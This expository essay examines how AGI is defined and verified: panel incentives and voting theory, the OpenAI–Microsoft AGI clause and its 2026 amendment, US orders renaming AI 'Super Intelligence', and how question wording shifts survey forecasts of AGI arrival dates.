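Greg Brockman's company sells Astra, and Jensen Huang's company sells the chips it runs on. Both would benefit if customers and investors believed that AGI had arrived. Gary Marcus has the opposite incentive, because he has spent years arguing that people overrate language models and would be embarrassed to announce that one of them is AGI. These incentives don't show that any of the three is wrong, but Goldman argues that a novice should give less weight to a claim that the speaker would have made whether or not it was true.

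Excluding everyone with a stake is the simplest remedy, but panels would lose valuable expertise. LEAP would lose its 76 industry experts, more than a fifth of the panel. Twenty of them work for OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or Nvidia, and may know about unreleased systems, training data and failures that outsiders can't see. AI Impacts' surveys already include too few such people by accident. A strict rule would also have to cover professors with company grants, economists who advise investors and critics who sell books, which might leave few well-informed people.

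Murphy and colleagues kept every panelist and adjusted the weights. They were particularly concerned about two groups whose share of the panel differed from their share of the people invited.

| Group | Share of those invited | Share of respondents | Share after weighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff of top AI labs | 18% | 8% | 16% |
| People with ties to effective altruism | 14% | 28% | 12% |

Effective altruism is a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, and many of its members worry about AI. Murphy and colleagues defined "ties" broadly enough to include working on AI safety. The adjustments did not substantially change the results, which suggests that neither group was distorting LEAP's forecasts much. But those forecasts were mostly about measurable things like electricity use and benchmark scores. A financial or ideological interest can more easily influence someone's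 answer when the question is whether a vague word applies.

Courts deal with a similar problem by separating witnesses from jurors. An AGI panel could let company staff and committed critics present evidence and answer questions, then leave the vote to people with less at stake. The voters would still hear most of what the staff and critics know, but they would depend on what the companies chose to disclose.

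### When more judges help

In 1785 the Marquis de Condorcet published a mathematical argument for trusting majorities. Suppose an odd number of judges, $n$, vote yes or no on a question that has a correct answer. Each is right with probability $p$, and their errors are independent. The probability that the majority is right is

$$P_n = \sum_{k=(n+1)/2}^{n} \binom{n}{k} p^k (1-p)^{n-k}$$

Here $k$ is the number of judges who get it right, and $\binom{n}{k}$ is the number of ways to choose those $k$ judges from the $n$. With five judges who are each right 70% of the time, the majority is right if three, four or five of them are:

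$$P_5 = 0.309 + 0.360 + 0.168 \approx 0.84$$

So five fairly good judges make a better one, with a success rate of 84%. With 25 such judges it would be about 98%.

The theorem also implies that if each judge is right less than half the time, adding judges makes the majority more likely to be wrong. In Jones and Bergen's experiment, judges facing GPT-4.5 with its persona picked out the real human only 27% of the time. If five of them had voted on the same pair and their errors were independent, the majority would have been right about 13% of the time.

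Independence is the condition people most often forget. If all five judges copy their opinion from one newspaper column that is right 70% of the time, the majority is also right 70% of the time, no more often than a single judge. A single impressive AI demonstration could make judges' opinions depend on one source in much the same way.

A worse problem for AGI is that the judges may be answering different questions. The hypothetical system met Ruth's definition but not Omar's. If three judges use Ruth's definition, two use Omar's, and each applies their own correctly 70% of the time, the panel will say yes about 58% of the time. If two use Ruth's and three use Omar's, it will say yes about 42% of the time. More skilful judges wouldn't solve this, because if nobody made mistakes, the first panel would always say yes and the second would always say no. The 84% figure is meaningless here because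 there is no single correct answer for the majority to find.

Panelists' professions could produce the same effect. A panel of nine might have to decide whether a system "matches a skilled adult at most kinds of mental work". All nine accept that the system learns unfamiliar tasks quickly, completes 80% of the tasks in a typical office job without help, and forgets everything when a conversation ends.

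| Profession | Vote | Reason | Seats on panel A | Seats on panel B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers | Yes | It learns new tasks without retraining | 4 | 3 |
| Psychologists | No | An adult who formed no lasting memories would be severely impaired | 2 | 3 |
| Specialists in office work | No | No employer could rely on someone who fails one task in five | 2 | 2 |
| Superforecasters | Yes | 80% is "most" | 1 | 1 |
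| **Verdict** | | | **Yes, 5–4** | **No, 5–4** |

Replacing one AI researcher with one psychologist reverses the verdict, even though the system is the same and nobody has misunderstood it. In practice, members of a profession are unlikely to all vote the same way. LEAP's four groups of experts hardly differed in their forecasts, but nobody has yet asked them to vote on whether a particular system is AGI.

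A panel could avoid some of this by voting on the facts separately. The psychologists would report how the system's memory compares with an adult's, and the specialists in office work would report which tasks it can finish. All nine people in the example would have signed the same report. They would still disagree about whether AGI requires a lasting memory. A bettor could learn that from the report, but not from a 5–4 vote.

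## What happened when contracts and governments had to define the term?

OpenAI and Microsoft had a contract that tied large sums of money to the arrival of AGI, and in October 2025 they assigned an expert panel to confirm it. They needed a definition and a judge, but each had a business that depended on the answer. Over seven years they changed the test, the judge and the stakes, and then made the main payments independent of whether AGI had arrived.

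### A licence for "pre-AGI" technology

When Microsoft invested in OpenAI in July 2019, OpenAI said it would license some of its "pre-AGI technologies" to pay for computing power, so it wouldn't have to concentrate on building a product. Willison (2026) traces the wording from there in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*. OpenAI's Charter already defined AGI, but Willison points out that companies signing a deal that depends on the definition need "something a little more concrete".

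Microsoft's contract with OpenAI became public only in 2026, as an exhibit in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. According to *Microsoft and OpenAI’s definition of AGI was just revealed* (2026), the 36-page contract defines AGI almost exactly as OpenAI's Charter does. The one visible difference is that the Charter refers to "systems" and the contract to "a highly autonomous system". On a strict reading, a hundred specialised programs that together did most of the world's work could satisfy the Charter but not the contract, though the drafters may not have intended any difference.

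According to OpenAI's description of its corporate structure, its own board would determine when the company had attained AGI, and Microsoft's licence wouldn't cover such a system. OpenAI's board could therefore end Microsoft's rights to a system by deciding that it outperformed people at "most" valuable work. An early declaration would have let OpenAI keep its best technology or license it to someone else, while Microsoft was better off the longer the board waited. In 2023 the finance columnist Matt Levine, whom Willison quotes, imagined OpenAI paying its investors their capped return and saying "bye". The investors would have had no legal recourse, because they had agreed to those terms.

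In practice, OpenAI had good reasons not to declare AGI. It needed Microsoft's money and computers to train its next model, and a declaration based on weak evidence would probably have led to a lawsuit. But those restraints would weaken as OpenAI found other investors and suppliers.

### The reported $100 billion test

In December 2024 the news site The Information reported that a 2023 agreement between OpenAI and Microsoft contained a financial test for AGI. Under the test, OpenAI would achieve AGI only when it had developed systems with "the ability to generate" the maximum profits to which its earliest investors, including Microsoft, were entitled, about $100 billion. The agreement was secret, so the report relied on documents that OpenAI had given to investors.

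The test favoured Microsoft, because OpenAI could no longer end the licence before it had technology capable of paying its investors in full. An investor could reasonably want that condition, but it is a strange definition of AGI, since a narrow program that ran a hugely profitable advertising business could meet it.

Willison asks whether this means that AGI is now "whenever" OpenAI's systems can make $100 billion. The reported wording, "only when", is weaker because it makes the profits a necessary condition but not necessarily a sufficient one. The contract could also have required a system that outperformed people at most work.

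The test is also harder to apply than it looks. An accountant can check profits that a company has already made, but "ability to generate" calls for a forecast. Suppose a new system is expected to earn $8 billion in its first year. If profits stay at that level, the total passes $100 billion in the thirteenth year. If competition reduces them by 10% a year, the total can never exceed

$$\frac{8}{1 - 0.9} = 80$$

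billion dollars, however long one waits. The same system would pass on one forecast and fail on the other, and each company would have a reason to prefer its own.

### A panel without names or rules

On 28 October 2025, OpenAI announced in *The next chapter of the Microsoft–OpenAI partnership* (2025) that an independent expert panel would verify any declaration of AGI it made. TechRadar noted that OpenAI could no longer decide the matter alone. The announcement also changed what depended on whether OpenAI had reached AGI.

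| Right or payment | When it would end | Who would gain from an early verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's exclusive rights to OpenAI's technology, and its cloud service's exclusive right to offer OpenAI's models to developers | At AGI | OpenAI |
| The revenue share | When the panel verified AGI | Mainly OpenAI |
| Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods | When the panel verified AGI, or after 2030 if that came first | OpenAI |
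| Limits on the computing used for models, if Microsoft used OpenAI's technology to develop AGI | When AGI was declared | Microsoft |
| Microsoft's licence to OpenAI's models and products | After 2032, with or without AGI | Neither |

A declaration of AGI now posed much less risk to Microsoft, because its licence had been extended to models developed after AGI and it was free to pursue AGI alone or with other partners.

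The revenue share still gave the companies opposite interests. *OpenAI ends its exclusive partnership with Microsoft* puts OpenAI's payments at 20% of revenue. If OpenAI took in $50 billion in some future year, a verdict twelve months earlier would save it $10 billion in payments to Microsoft. Microsoft owned about 27% of OpenAI, so if the savings raised OpenAI's value by the same amount, Microsoft would get back $2.7 billion through its shares and end up $7.3 billion worse off.

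Under the published terms, the process started only when OpenAI declared AGI. The panel could block a premature claim, but the announcement described no way for the panel or Microsoft to force a declaration if OpenAI preferred to wait. OpenAI might have waited if, for example, it thought declaring AGI would bring stricter regulation. The lack of a panel verdict would therefore not have indicated whether AGI existed.

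The announcement also words the AGI condition differently for different rights, using "AGI", AGI "being declared" and the panel "verifies AGI". If the panel had taken six months to reach a verdict, Microsoft's computing limits would apparently have ended at the start of those six months and its revenue share at the end. The announcement doesn't make clear which date would have ended its exclusivity. The contract may be more precise.

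In the announcement, OpenAI didn't say who would sit on the panel, who would choose its members, what evidence they would see, or what definition they would apply. If OpenAI picked all the members, the panel would be much less independent than if each company picked one and those two picked a third, as often happens in commercial arbitration.

It doesn't mention a standard of proof, although this alone could decide the outcome. Suppose every panellist thinks there is a 70% chance that a system meets the definition. They should verify AGI if the rule is "more likely than not", as in most civil lawsuits, but refuse if it is "beyond reasonable doubt". Billions of dollars would then depend on a rule that the public had never seen.

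OpenAI (2026) published a *Joint Statement from OpenAI and Microsoft* on 27 February 2026, the day it announced new funding and a partnership with Amazon, to make clear that its deal with Microsoft hadn't changed. The companies said that the contractual definition of AGI and the process for deciding whether it had been achieved remained the same, but they didn't quote the definition. Outsiders couldn't tell whether the panel would use the 2019 wording, the reported profit test, both or neither. The trial exhibit has since revealed the original definition, but not the definition as it stood by 2025. Neither the February statement nor OpenAI's next announcement about the partnership, in April, named any panel members, explained how they would be selected or gave a standard of proof.

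Both chief executives had meanwhile played down the term. The Decoder found it ironic that Sam Altman called AGI "not a super useful term" in August 2025 and then used it as a condition in a deal worth billions a few months later. Satya Nadella of Microsoft had also dismissed the idea of companies declaring their own AGI milestones. Both men could have been right about the term and still needed it, because the old contract already contained it and neither company would give up its rights without getting something in return.

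### Did the April 2026 amendment end the clause?

Two months after the joint statement, the companies changed their deal again. *The next phase of the Microsoft OpenAI partnership* (OpenAI, 2026) said that OpenAI's payments to Microsoft would continue through 2030, "independent of OpenAI’s technology progress", at the same percentage but with a cap on the total. Microsoft stopped paying a revenue share to OpenAI. It kept its licence to OpenAI's models and products through 2032, but the licence was no longer exclusive.

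The announcement doesn't mention AGI or the panel, so the end of the AGI clause is an inference. Willison makes it with the qualification "as far as I can tell". Field (2026) states it in her headline, *Microsoft and OpenAI’s famed AGI agreement is dead*, and Directions on Microsoft (2026) also takes the wording to mean that the "until AGI" clause has gone. *OpenAI ends its exclusive partnership with Microsoft* more cautiously calls the wording "an apparent reference" to the clause.

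The inference is very strong for the payments. It's hard to see what "technology progress" could refer to if not AGI, and a verdict from the panel could no longer stop them. Exclusivity was also gone, so AGI couldn't end it. But under the October terms, a verdict would also have ended Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's research methods, which the April announcement doesn't mention. If that provision survived, the panel could still have something to decide. "Dead" is probably right for most of the clause, but only the unpublished contract could confirm it for the rest.

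Microsoft and OpenAI made the amendment without agreeing on what AGI is. Microsoft no longer risked losing its income if AGI was declared early, and OpenAI got a cap on its payments and more freedom to sell through Microsoft's competitors.

It also affects how to read Greg Brockman's remark in September 2026 that "we're there". A year earlier, Microsoft's lawyers might have asked whether the remark counted as a declaration by OpenAI. By September the payments no longer depended on such a declaration, so Brockman could talk about the AGI era without asking a panel to verify the claim, though OpenAI still stood to benefit from the publicity.

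### Musk asks a court to decide

In February 2024, Elon Musk, who helped found OpenAI and later started a competing company, filed a suit asking a California state court to find that GPT-4 was AGI and therefore outside Microsoft's licence. His complaint drew on a paper in which Microsoft's own researchers had described GPT-4 as an early and incomplete form of AGI.

Musk's argument cleverly used Microsoft's enthusiasm for the model as evidence that Microsoft had no right to sell it, but it was weak on the merits. The researchers had called the system incomplete, and the contract required it to outperform humans at most economically valuable work, which GPT-4 plainly didn't do. Hendrycks and colleagues later scored GPT-4 at 27% under their definition of AGI. Musk also wasn't a party to the licence he wanted the court to interpret.

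He withdrew the suit in June 2024, before the judge had ruled on whether it could go ahead, and then sued in federal court. OpenAI's answer and counterclaims (2025) in that case describe AGI as "artificial intelligence with the ability to outperform humans". OpenAI was summarizing its mission there, not proposing a test for the court to apply, and the phrase taken literally would include a chess program.

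The federal case went to trial in Oakland in 2026 on claims of breach of charitable trust, fraud and unjust enrichment. Bloomberg Government's *Musk Put on Defensive Over His Financial Commitment to OpenAI* reports that Musk wanted up to $134 billion in damages, the removal of Altman and Brockman, and the reversal of OpenAI's for-profit conversion. A jury could decide whether OpenAI's leaders had betrayed its founding purpose without deciding whether any model was AGI. Drew's *AGI Is the Elephant in the Musk v. OpenAI Courtroom*, from the day of the closing arguments, treats AGI as a major subject that the trial had set aside. No court is known to have ruled on whether GPT-4 was AGI.

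### Washington renames AI

Governments have less need than contract partners to say when AGI arrives, but they must say which technology their laws cover. In September 2026 the US government renamed that technology but kept the definition.

President Trump asked his followers to choose between "Superior", "Extreme" and "Supreme Intelligence", then announced "Super Intelligence", which wasn't one of the options. On 29 September he signed the White House's *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026), which the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) presents as an order to replace the term "Artificial Intelligence". Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’* reprints the text and explains that the new name is meant to improve public opinion of AI. It cites a poll in which 71% of respondents wanted stricter guardrails on the technology.

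Federal agencies must now write "Super Intelligence" or "SI" in their letters, websites, reports and other non-statutory documents, as far as the law permits. They don't have to change existing regulations or contracts. The order gives the new term the definition that federal law already uses for artificial intelligence (15 U.S.C. § 9401(3)). Business Today's *'AI is like fake news'* summarises that definition as a machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives set by humans.

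The definition is broad because Congress wanted to cover a whole field. It includes email spam filters and programs that suggest films, both of which are Super Intelligence under the order. But AI researchers usually use the word to mean a machine that surpasses people in every domain and would come after AGI. Croxton (2026), in *'Super Intelligence'*, therefore describes the change as an attempt to rebrand AI with "an existing term of art".

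So the order is no evidence that the government thinks AGI or superintelligence exists, even though its first section says today's best systems represent "a new era of Super Intelligence". Someone who bet in 2025 that a US agency would acknowledge superintelligence by 2027 could claim to have won by pointing to a spam filter.

California's governor, Gavin Newsom, responded the next day. Hindustan Times' *California Governor Gavin Newsom keeps ‘artificial intelligence’ name unchanged* reproduces his order, which directs state agencies to keep using "Artificial Intelligence" and "AI" whatever the federal government calls it, unless the law requires otherwise. Newsom adds that a new name can't distract "a person of normal intelligence" from a failure to deal with the risks. His order doesn't define AI. The two orders don't conflict legally, because each applies only to the issuing government's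 own officials. State and federal officials could use different names for the same chatbot, but neither order would change the law that applied to it.

### What happened by the deadline

Trump's order also gave his science adviser 60 days, until 28 November, to send him proposed legislative language defining "Super Intelligence" in a way that reflected the abilities praised in the order's first section. The adviser had to assess whether the new definition should modify, expand or replace the existing definition of AI, and propose matching changes to other laws where appropriate.

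A narrower definition would be difficult to draft. The first section refers to systems that "amplify human ingenuity" and "unlock new forms of creativity", but it gives no way to test for either. A definition limited to such systems might exclude ordinary software that existing AI laws also cover, such as a program that ranks job applicants. Keeping the broad definition would keep that software covered, but the name would still suggest abilities far beyond those the law required. Only Congress could write either definition into a statute.

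No proposed definition seems to have become public by 30 November. The order required the adviser only to submit a proposed definition to the president, so he may have met the deadline without anyone outside the White House seeing it.

On the day of the deadline, Trump instead wrote that the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the stock market, would soon make the new term mandatory. He didn't say for whom. According to The Straits Times' *Trump says US regulator plans to mandate use of ‘super intelligence’ term* (2026), the SEC could issue guidance or question companies that used the old term in their filings, but a binding rule would probably need a formal process with an analysis of costs and benefits. Companies could also sue, arguing that the government was violating the First Amendment by dictating their words. One of the SEC's statutes lets it define terms and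 treat similar ones as misleading if they might confuse investors. But a shareholder who knows the usual meaning of "superintelligence" could find the mandatory term more confusing than the old one.

The SEC had announced no formal change by 30 November, according to IBTimes UK's *'The Path To Losing All 50 States'*. The SEC had held a roundtable under the new name, and the Commerce Department had used the name in a notice about exports. The Food and Drug Administration adopted the name in public communications on 16 November and told companies that the order created no new obligations for those submitting information to the agency.

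## How far do definitions move the forecast dates?

Rewording a question about a technology can move people's forecasts by decades. The best evidence comes from an AI Impacts survey that asked some researchers when they expected high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) and others when they expected full automation of labour (FAOL). AI Impacts assigned the questions at random, so a large gap between the answers must come from the questions rather than from differences between the people answering them.

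### Every task or every occupation

Grace and colleagues say HLMI exists when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". They define an occupation as fully automatable "when unaided machines can accomplish it better and more cheaply than human workers", and FAOL as the point when "all occupations are fully automatable". For both questions, they told participants to ignore work for which being human is an advantage in itself, such as jury service, and to think about "feasibility, not adoption".

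An occupation is a collection of tasks, or perhaps one big task. If machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, they can presumably do every occupation too, so FAOL should arrive no later than HLMI. But in every survey, the researchers predicted that FAOL would arrive more than half a century after HLMI.

| Survey | 50% chance of HLMI | 50% chance of FAOL | Gap in years |
|---|---|---|---|
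| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 |
| 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 |

The last row comes from Portfolio's article on the survey that AI Impacts ran in December 2024 and published in September 2026. The HLMI date moved 19 years earlier between 2016 and 2024, a period that includes the launch of ChatGPT. Within the 2024 survey, asking about occupations instead of tasks produced a date 56 years later.

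Taken literally, the answers describe a strange future. In *AI Impacts Survey*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, writing as thezvi, asked whether researchers really expect AI to become better than humans at everything and people then to delay making full use of it for several generations. For two of those generations, AI would be doing AI research better and more cheaply than humans. Each researcher got only one of the questions, so no individual need believe this. But the two groups should hold similar views, so at least one set of answers is a poor guide to what researchers think.

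The instructions rule out slow adoption, which would normally explain a delay between machines being able to do a job and actually doing it. However, some people may have forgotten the instructions while picturing real surgeons and shop assistants.

Grace and colleagues say they don't know what causes the gap. They point out two other differences between the questions. Only the HLMI question told people to assume that science would continue without a major disruption, so the FAOL group may have allowed for wars and other disasters. That can't explain much. In the version that asked for probabilities, the median answer was a 30% chance of HLMI within 20 years and a 2% chance of FAOL. If FAOL is at least as likely as HLMI when science isn't disrupted, then

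$$0.02 \geq P(\text{no disruption}) \times 0.30$$

and the chance of no disruption is at most 7%. Researchers would have to consider a civilisation-scale setback within 20 years about 93% likely.

The other difference is that participants answered warm-up questions before giving a date for FAOL. They had to estimate when truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers would be automated, then think of an occupation that would be among the last to be automated. Someone who has just thought of a hard case, such as childminding, is likely to keep it in mind, whereas someone asked only about "every task" may picture ordinary tasks and overlook the hard ones. This explanation is more plausible, and AI Impacts could test it by giving the HLMI group the same warm-up.

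A third kind of question offers some support for the earlier dates. Grace and colleagues asked researchers what share of the progress needed for human-level performance their own area had made since they started working in it. At the same rate, the remaining progress would take a median of 19 more years, close to the 24 years for HLMI and far from the 93 for FAOL. But human-level performance in one area, such as image recognition, is much less than the ability to do every job.

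### Naming a year or naming a probability

AI Impacts also varied what people had to fill in. Half the participants named the years by which a milestone would have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance. The rest gave the chance of reaching it within fixed periods, such as 10, 20 and 40 years. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, went back to the raw answers from 2023. These are the medians:

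| Milestone | Asked for a year: 50% chance | Asked for a probability: within 20 years | Asked for a probability: longest period |
|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI | In 20 years | 30% | 50% within 40 years |
| FAOL | In 70 years | 2% | 10% within 50 years |

For HLMI, asking for a probability doubles the forecast wait from 20 years to 40. The wait also doubles in the figures mentioned earlier, from 17 years to 34, which Grace and colleagues calculated by fitting a smooth curve to each person's answers and averaging the curves.

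This effect also appeared for the job of retail salesperson, so it doesn't depend on vague words like "every task". When researchers were asked for the year with a 50% chance of automating that job, about 85% of them chose 2043 or earlier. When they were asked for the chance by 2043, the median answer was 50%. Listing periods of up to 50 years in the question may make a long wait seem normal. Part of the spread in published dates therefore comes from people answering the same question differently depending on how it is asked, and a better definition of AGI wouldn't remove it.

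The FAOL date is especially unstable because opinion is polarised. Adamczewski found that for 2080 and 2100, many researchers' curves put the chance of FAOL near zero and many others put it near 100%. Averaging the two camps gives a curve that rises very slowly, from 20% in 2051 to 80% in 2843 on his reconstruction. A few people changing camps can therefore move the 50% date by decades, which may be one reason it has jumped between 2098 and 2164.

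He recommends treating HLMI and FAOL as two wordings of one question and combining the answers, which gives a median of 2073. He bases this on how papers cite the 2023 survey. Of the first 20 he found, seven quoted at least one of the two dates, and six of those quoted only HLMI. Readers of those six wouldn't know that a similar question had produced a date 69 years later. Combining the answers makes it harder for writers to pick the date they prefer, but neither group gave 2073 as its date, and the combined figure hides how much the answers varied with the wording.

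### What each forecast is a forecast of

Forecasts from different organisations vary in more than their wording, so it helps to compare two estimates from one person. In Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*, Scott Alexander defines AGI as AI intelligent enough to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs. He gives it a 25% chance by 2027, 50% by 2034 and 75% by 2045. He also gives even odds that AI will be doing half of such jobs less than ten years after that. If he used "AGI" for this second milestone, his date would move from 2034 to somewhere in the mid-2040s without any change in his views.

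The AI Futures Project uses a mathematical model of AI progress to forecast dates for several milestones, including an "automated coder" and, later, superintelligence. A date from the model means little unless you know which milestone it refers to. *TasteVal* (2026) quotes a median of mid-2030 (2030.5) for superintelligence.

The table puts these next to the forecasts discussed earlier. The Metaculus dates come from the site's list of AGI questions.

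| Forecast | What has to happen | Who answered, and when | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metaculus, "weakly general AI" | One system passes four tests, including an Atari game | About 1,800 users, July 2026 | August 2028 |
| Cybernews poll | AI does a wide range of intellectual tasks as well as a well-trained person | 103 researchers, October 2026 | In 3–5 years |
| AI Futures Model | Superintelligence | A mathematical model, as quoted in October 2026 | Mid-2030 |
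| Metaculus, "first general AI" | One system passes four harder tests, including assembling a model car | About 1,900 users, July 2026 | October 2032 |
| Scott Alexander | AI could do 90% of knowledge-work jobs | One blogger | 2034 |
| AI Impacts, HLMI | Machines could do every task better and more cheaply | AI researchers, December 2024 | 2042 |
| LEAP, superforecasters | Most panellists agree that AI beats 90th-percentile professionals in every desk job | April–May 2026 | 2047, if before 2100 |
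| LEAP, experts | The same | April–May 2026 | 2050, if before 2100 |
| AI Impacts, FAOL | Machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply | AI researchers, December 2024 | 2098 |

The Cybernews figure is the middle answer in the poll that Playtech reported. The researchers' answer differs from that of LEAP's experts by about 20 years. The poll asked about good performance on "a wide range" of tasks, while LEAP's definition requires a higher level of performance in every desk occupation. The respondents were also different people, so these two results alone can't show how much of the gap comes from the definition.

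Different definitions sometimes can't explain the gap between two forecasts, because a harder milestone can't come before an easier one. Superintelligence is harder than anything in LEAP's definition of AGI, yet the AI Futures Model's date for it is about 20 years earlier than the LEAP experts' date for AGI. LEAP's definition also includes conditions unrelated to ability: customers must be able to buy the system, it must cost no more than five times as much as human labour, and the panel must recognise it. For these to explain the gap, superintelligence would have to spend most of two decades unavailable to customers, too expensive or unrecognised. It's much more likely that the modellers and the experts disagree about how fast AI will improve.

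### Why did "weakly general AI" move further away?

Forecasts can also change while the definition stays more or less the same. On 31 August 2025, the median forecast for Metaculus' *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (2020) was 19 April 2027. Two months after that, the forecast date was six months later. The table compares this question with the harder one, Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020).

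| Date of the forecast | "Weakly general AI" | "First general AI" |
|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | 19 April 2027 | July 2032 |
| 30 October 2025 | 17 October 2027 | June 2033 |
| 26 July 2026 | 23 August 2028 | October 2032 |

Between August 2025 and July 2026, the forecast date for the weak definition moved 16 months later, even though AI models improved a great deal. The date was just under 20 months away at the start of that period and 25 months away at the end.

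It would be natural to conclude that they had become less impressed with AI. But a median can move later simply because time passes and the event doesn't happen. In August 2025, the forecast gave a 25% chance by 9 January 2026, 50% by 19 April 2027 and 75% by 5 June 2030. If one spreads the probability evenly between those dates, about 36% of it lay before 26 July 2026. Suppose forecasters then ruled out everything before that day and changed nothing else. The remaining 64% has its midpoint where the old forecast reached

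$$36\% + \frac{64\%}{2} = 68\%$$

which was in July 2029. The actual median was almost a year earlier.

That calculation overstates the effect, because the question can still resolve to a past date. Forecasters who thought such a resolution likely had less reason to rule out the first half of 2026. If they had ruled out no dates, the median would have stayed at April 2027. The real figure lies between these extremes, so the passage of time could explain the whole delay even if no one became more pessimistic about the technology.

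The harder question supports this. The same calculation would have moved its median to about 2034, but in July 2026 the median was October 2032, only three months later than in August 2025. If forecasters had lost faith in AI progress, they would probably have pushed this date back too. However, Metaculus made the question easier by dropping the 75% minimum in every subject, which may have pulled the date earlier.

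Neglected tests are another likely cause, since better models don't bring the weak question closer to resolving if nobody runs its tests on them. Forecasters who noticed this could have moved their dates later even if they had become more impressed with AI. The medians can't show how many reasoned this way, but the forecasters' written comments might.

Two other explanations look weaker. One is the arrival of new forecasters, but the total rose only from 1,674 to about 1,800, and so few people could hardly move an ordinary median by 16 months. They would have more influence if the site gave recent forecasts extra weight. The other is a change to the weak question's rules. The only apparent change, dropping the limit on SAT papers in the training data, made the question easier and should have moved the date earlier.

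### Agreeing about everything except AGI

Four invented forecasters show how misleading a single AGI date can be. Leila and Jonas agree completely on what AI will be able to do, while Sofia and Kenji disagree with each other about it.

| Milestone | Leila and Jonas | Sofia | Kenji |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI completes month-long office projects without help | 2030 | 2032 | 2040 |
| AI does 90% of desk jobs better and more cheaply than people | 2036 | 2040 | 2055 |
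| AI and robots can do every job, including plumbing | 2050 | 2048 | 2080 |

Leila and Jonas agree on every row of the table, but Leila calls the first milestone AGI and Jonas calls the last one AGI, so they give dates of 2030 and 2050. A journalist could present them as an optimist and a sceptic, even though they would give the same advice to a student choosing a career.

Sofia and Kenji both give 2040 as the date for AGI, but Sofia means AI that can do desk jobs and Kenji means AI that can complete month-long office projects. Their forecasts are 8 years apart for those projects, 15 for desk jobs and 32 for physical work. Sofia would bet that AI will complete such projects by 2036, and Kenji would bet against it.

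### Changing one thing at a time

To find out why two dates differ, one has to change either the definition or the people and keep the other fixed. Let $D_A(x)$ be the year that person $A$ gives for definition $x$. If $A$ uses definition $x$ and $B$ uses definition $y$, the gap between their dates is

$$D_A(x) - D_B(y) = \left[D_A(x) - D_A(y)\right] + \left[D_A(y) - D_B(y)\right]$$

The first bracket is how far the date moves when one person switches definitions, and the second is how far apart two people's dates are under the same definition. If $A$ is Jonas and $B$ is Leila, the brackets are 20 and 0, so they disagree only about what the word means. For Sofia and Kenji, the brackets are 8 and −8, which cancel out.

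The split can depend on whose dates are used. Using Kenji's dates for both milestones instead of Sofia's gives 15 and −15, because he expects a longer delay between office projects and desk jobs. It's therefore safer to publish all the dates than to say that some percentage of a disagreement is "just definitions".

Surveys can apply the same method to groups. Asking everyone about every definition gives complete information, but people who see HLMI and FAOL side by side will probably notice the connection and make their answers consistent. Randomly assigning each respondent one definition, as in AI Impacts' surveys, shows how people answer each wording on its own.

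Asking two groups the same question is just as useful, provided the words mean the same thing to both. In *The AI expectations gap*, Sacher, Cotter and colleagues (2026) surveyed US adults and the staff of the AI company Anthropic. More than half of the staff thought AI would be capable of at least 80% of their current work by 2030, while only 5% of US workers thought the same about their own jobs. But the two groups were thinking of different jobs, and much of the staff's work may be easier to automate than a nurse's or a roofer's. On a question that didn't refer to the respondent's own job, 91% of staff and 39% of US adults expected AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, though people may differ about what counts as Nobel-level.

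LEAP's question about when AI will manage eight-hour software tasks 80% of the time leaves much less room for interpretation. The Forecasting Research Institute reports median answers of 2028 for superforecasters, 2030 for experts and 2037 for members of the public. All three groups expected AI to manage tasks of between 3 and 3.5 hours at the end of 2026, so they mostly disagreed about progress after that. Going from the experts' 3.4 hours to eight takes only 1.2 doublings, so their two medians imply well over two years per doubling, while the public's imply about seven. Mythos roughly doubled the record of 1.5 hours during the survey, although one jump is weak evidence about the average pace.

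### How much of the spread is real disagreement?

AI Impacts' 2023 data come closest to an answer because they allow several comparisons within one survey. In the raw answers from people who named years, asking about occupations instead of tasks moved the median wait by 50 years. For HLMI, asking for probabilities instead of years moved it by about 20. Among people who answered the same HLMI question in the same format, the middle 70% put the date by which HLMI had a 50% chance of arriving between 7 and 50 years away, a range of 43 years.

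So even when the wording is fixed, researchers' forecasts differ by roughly as much as a change of wording can shift the median. The three figures can't be treated as shares of a total, because two are shifts between medians and the third is a range across individuals. The 43 years also reflect more than disagreement about the future, since some people may have read "every task" more strictly than others, or given an answer they would have changed the next day. Adamczewski concedes that a purist might call the experts' opinion "undefined or unstable" rather than divided.

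HLMI and FAOL are nearly the same event described in two ways, whereas Leila and Jonas mean clearly different events by AGI. The 50-year gap between the HLMI and FAOL forecasts therefore shows how strongly wording can affect an answer, but it doesn't measure how far apart the usual definitions of AGI are. To measure that, someone would have to split one panel randomly into thirds and give one third LEAP's definition, another the Metaculus tests and the last the HLMI question. Without such a survey, we can't tell how much of most of the differences between rows in the table of forecasts comes from definitions and how much from beliefs.

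LEAP holds its AGI definition fixed and finds a difference of only three years between experts and superforecasters. But two groups can have nearly the same median even when the people within each disagree widely. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) quotes an example from LEAP's 2025 survey that doesn't depend on a definition of AGI. LEAP asked how likely AI was to solve one of the Millennium Prize Problems, a short list of famous open questions in mathematics, by 2040. One quarter of the experts gave an 81% chance and another quarter only 30%.

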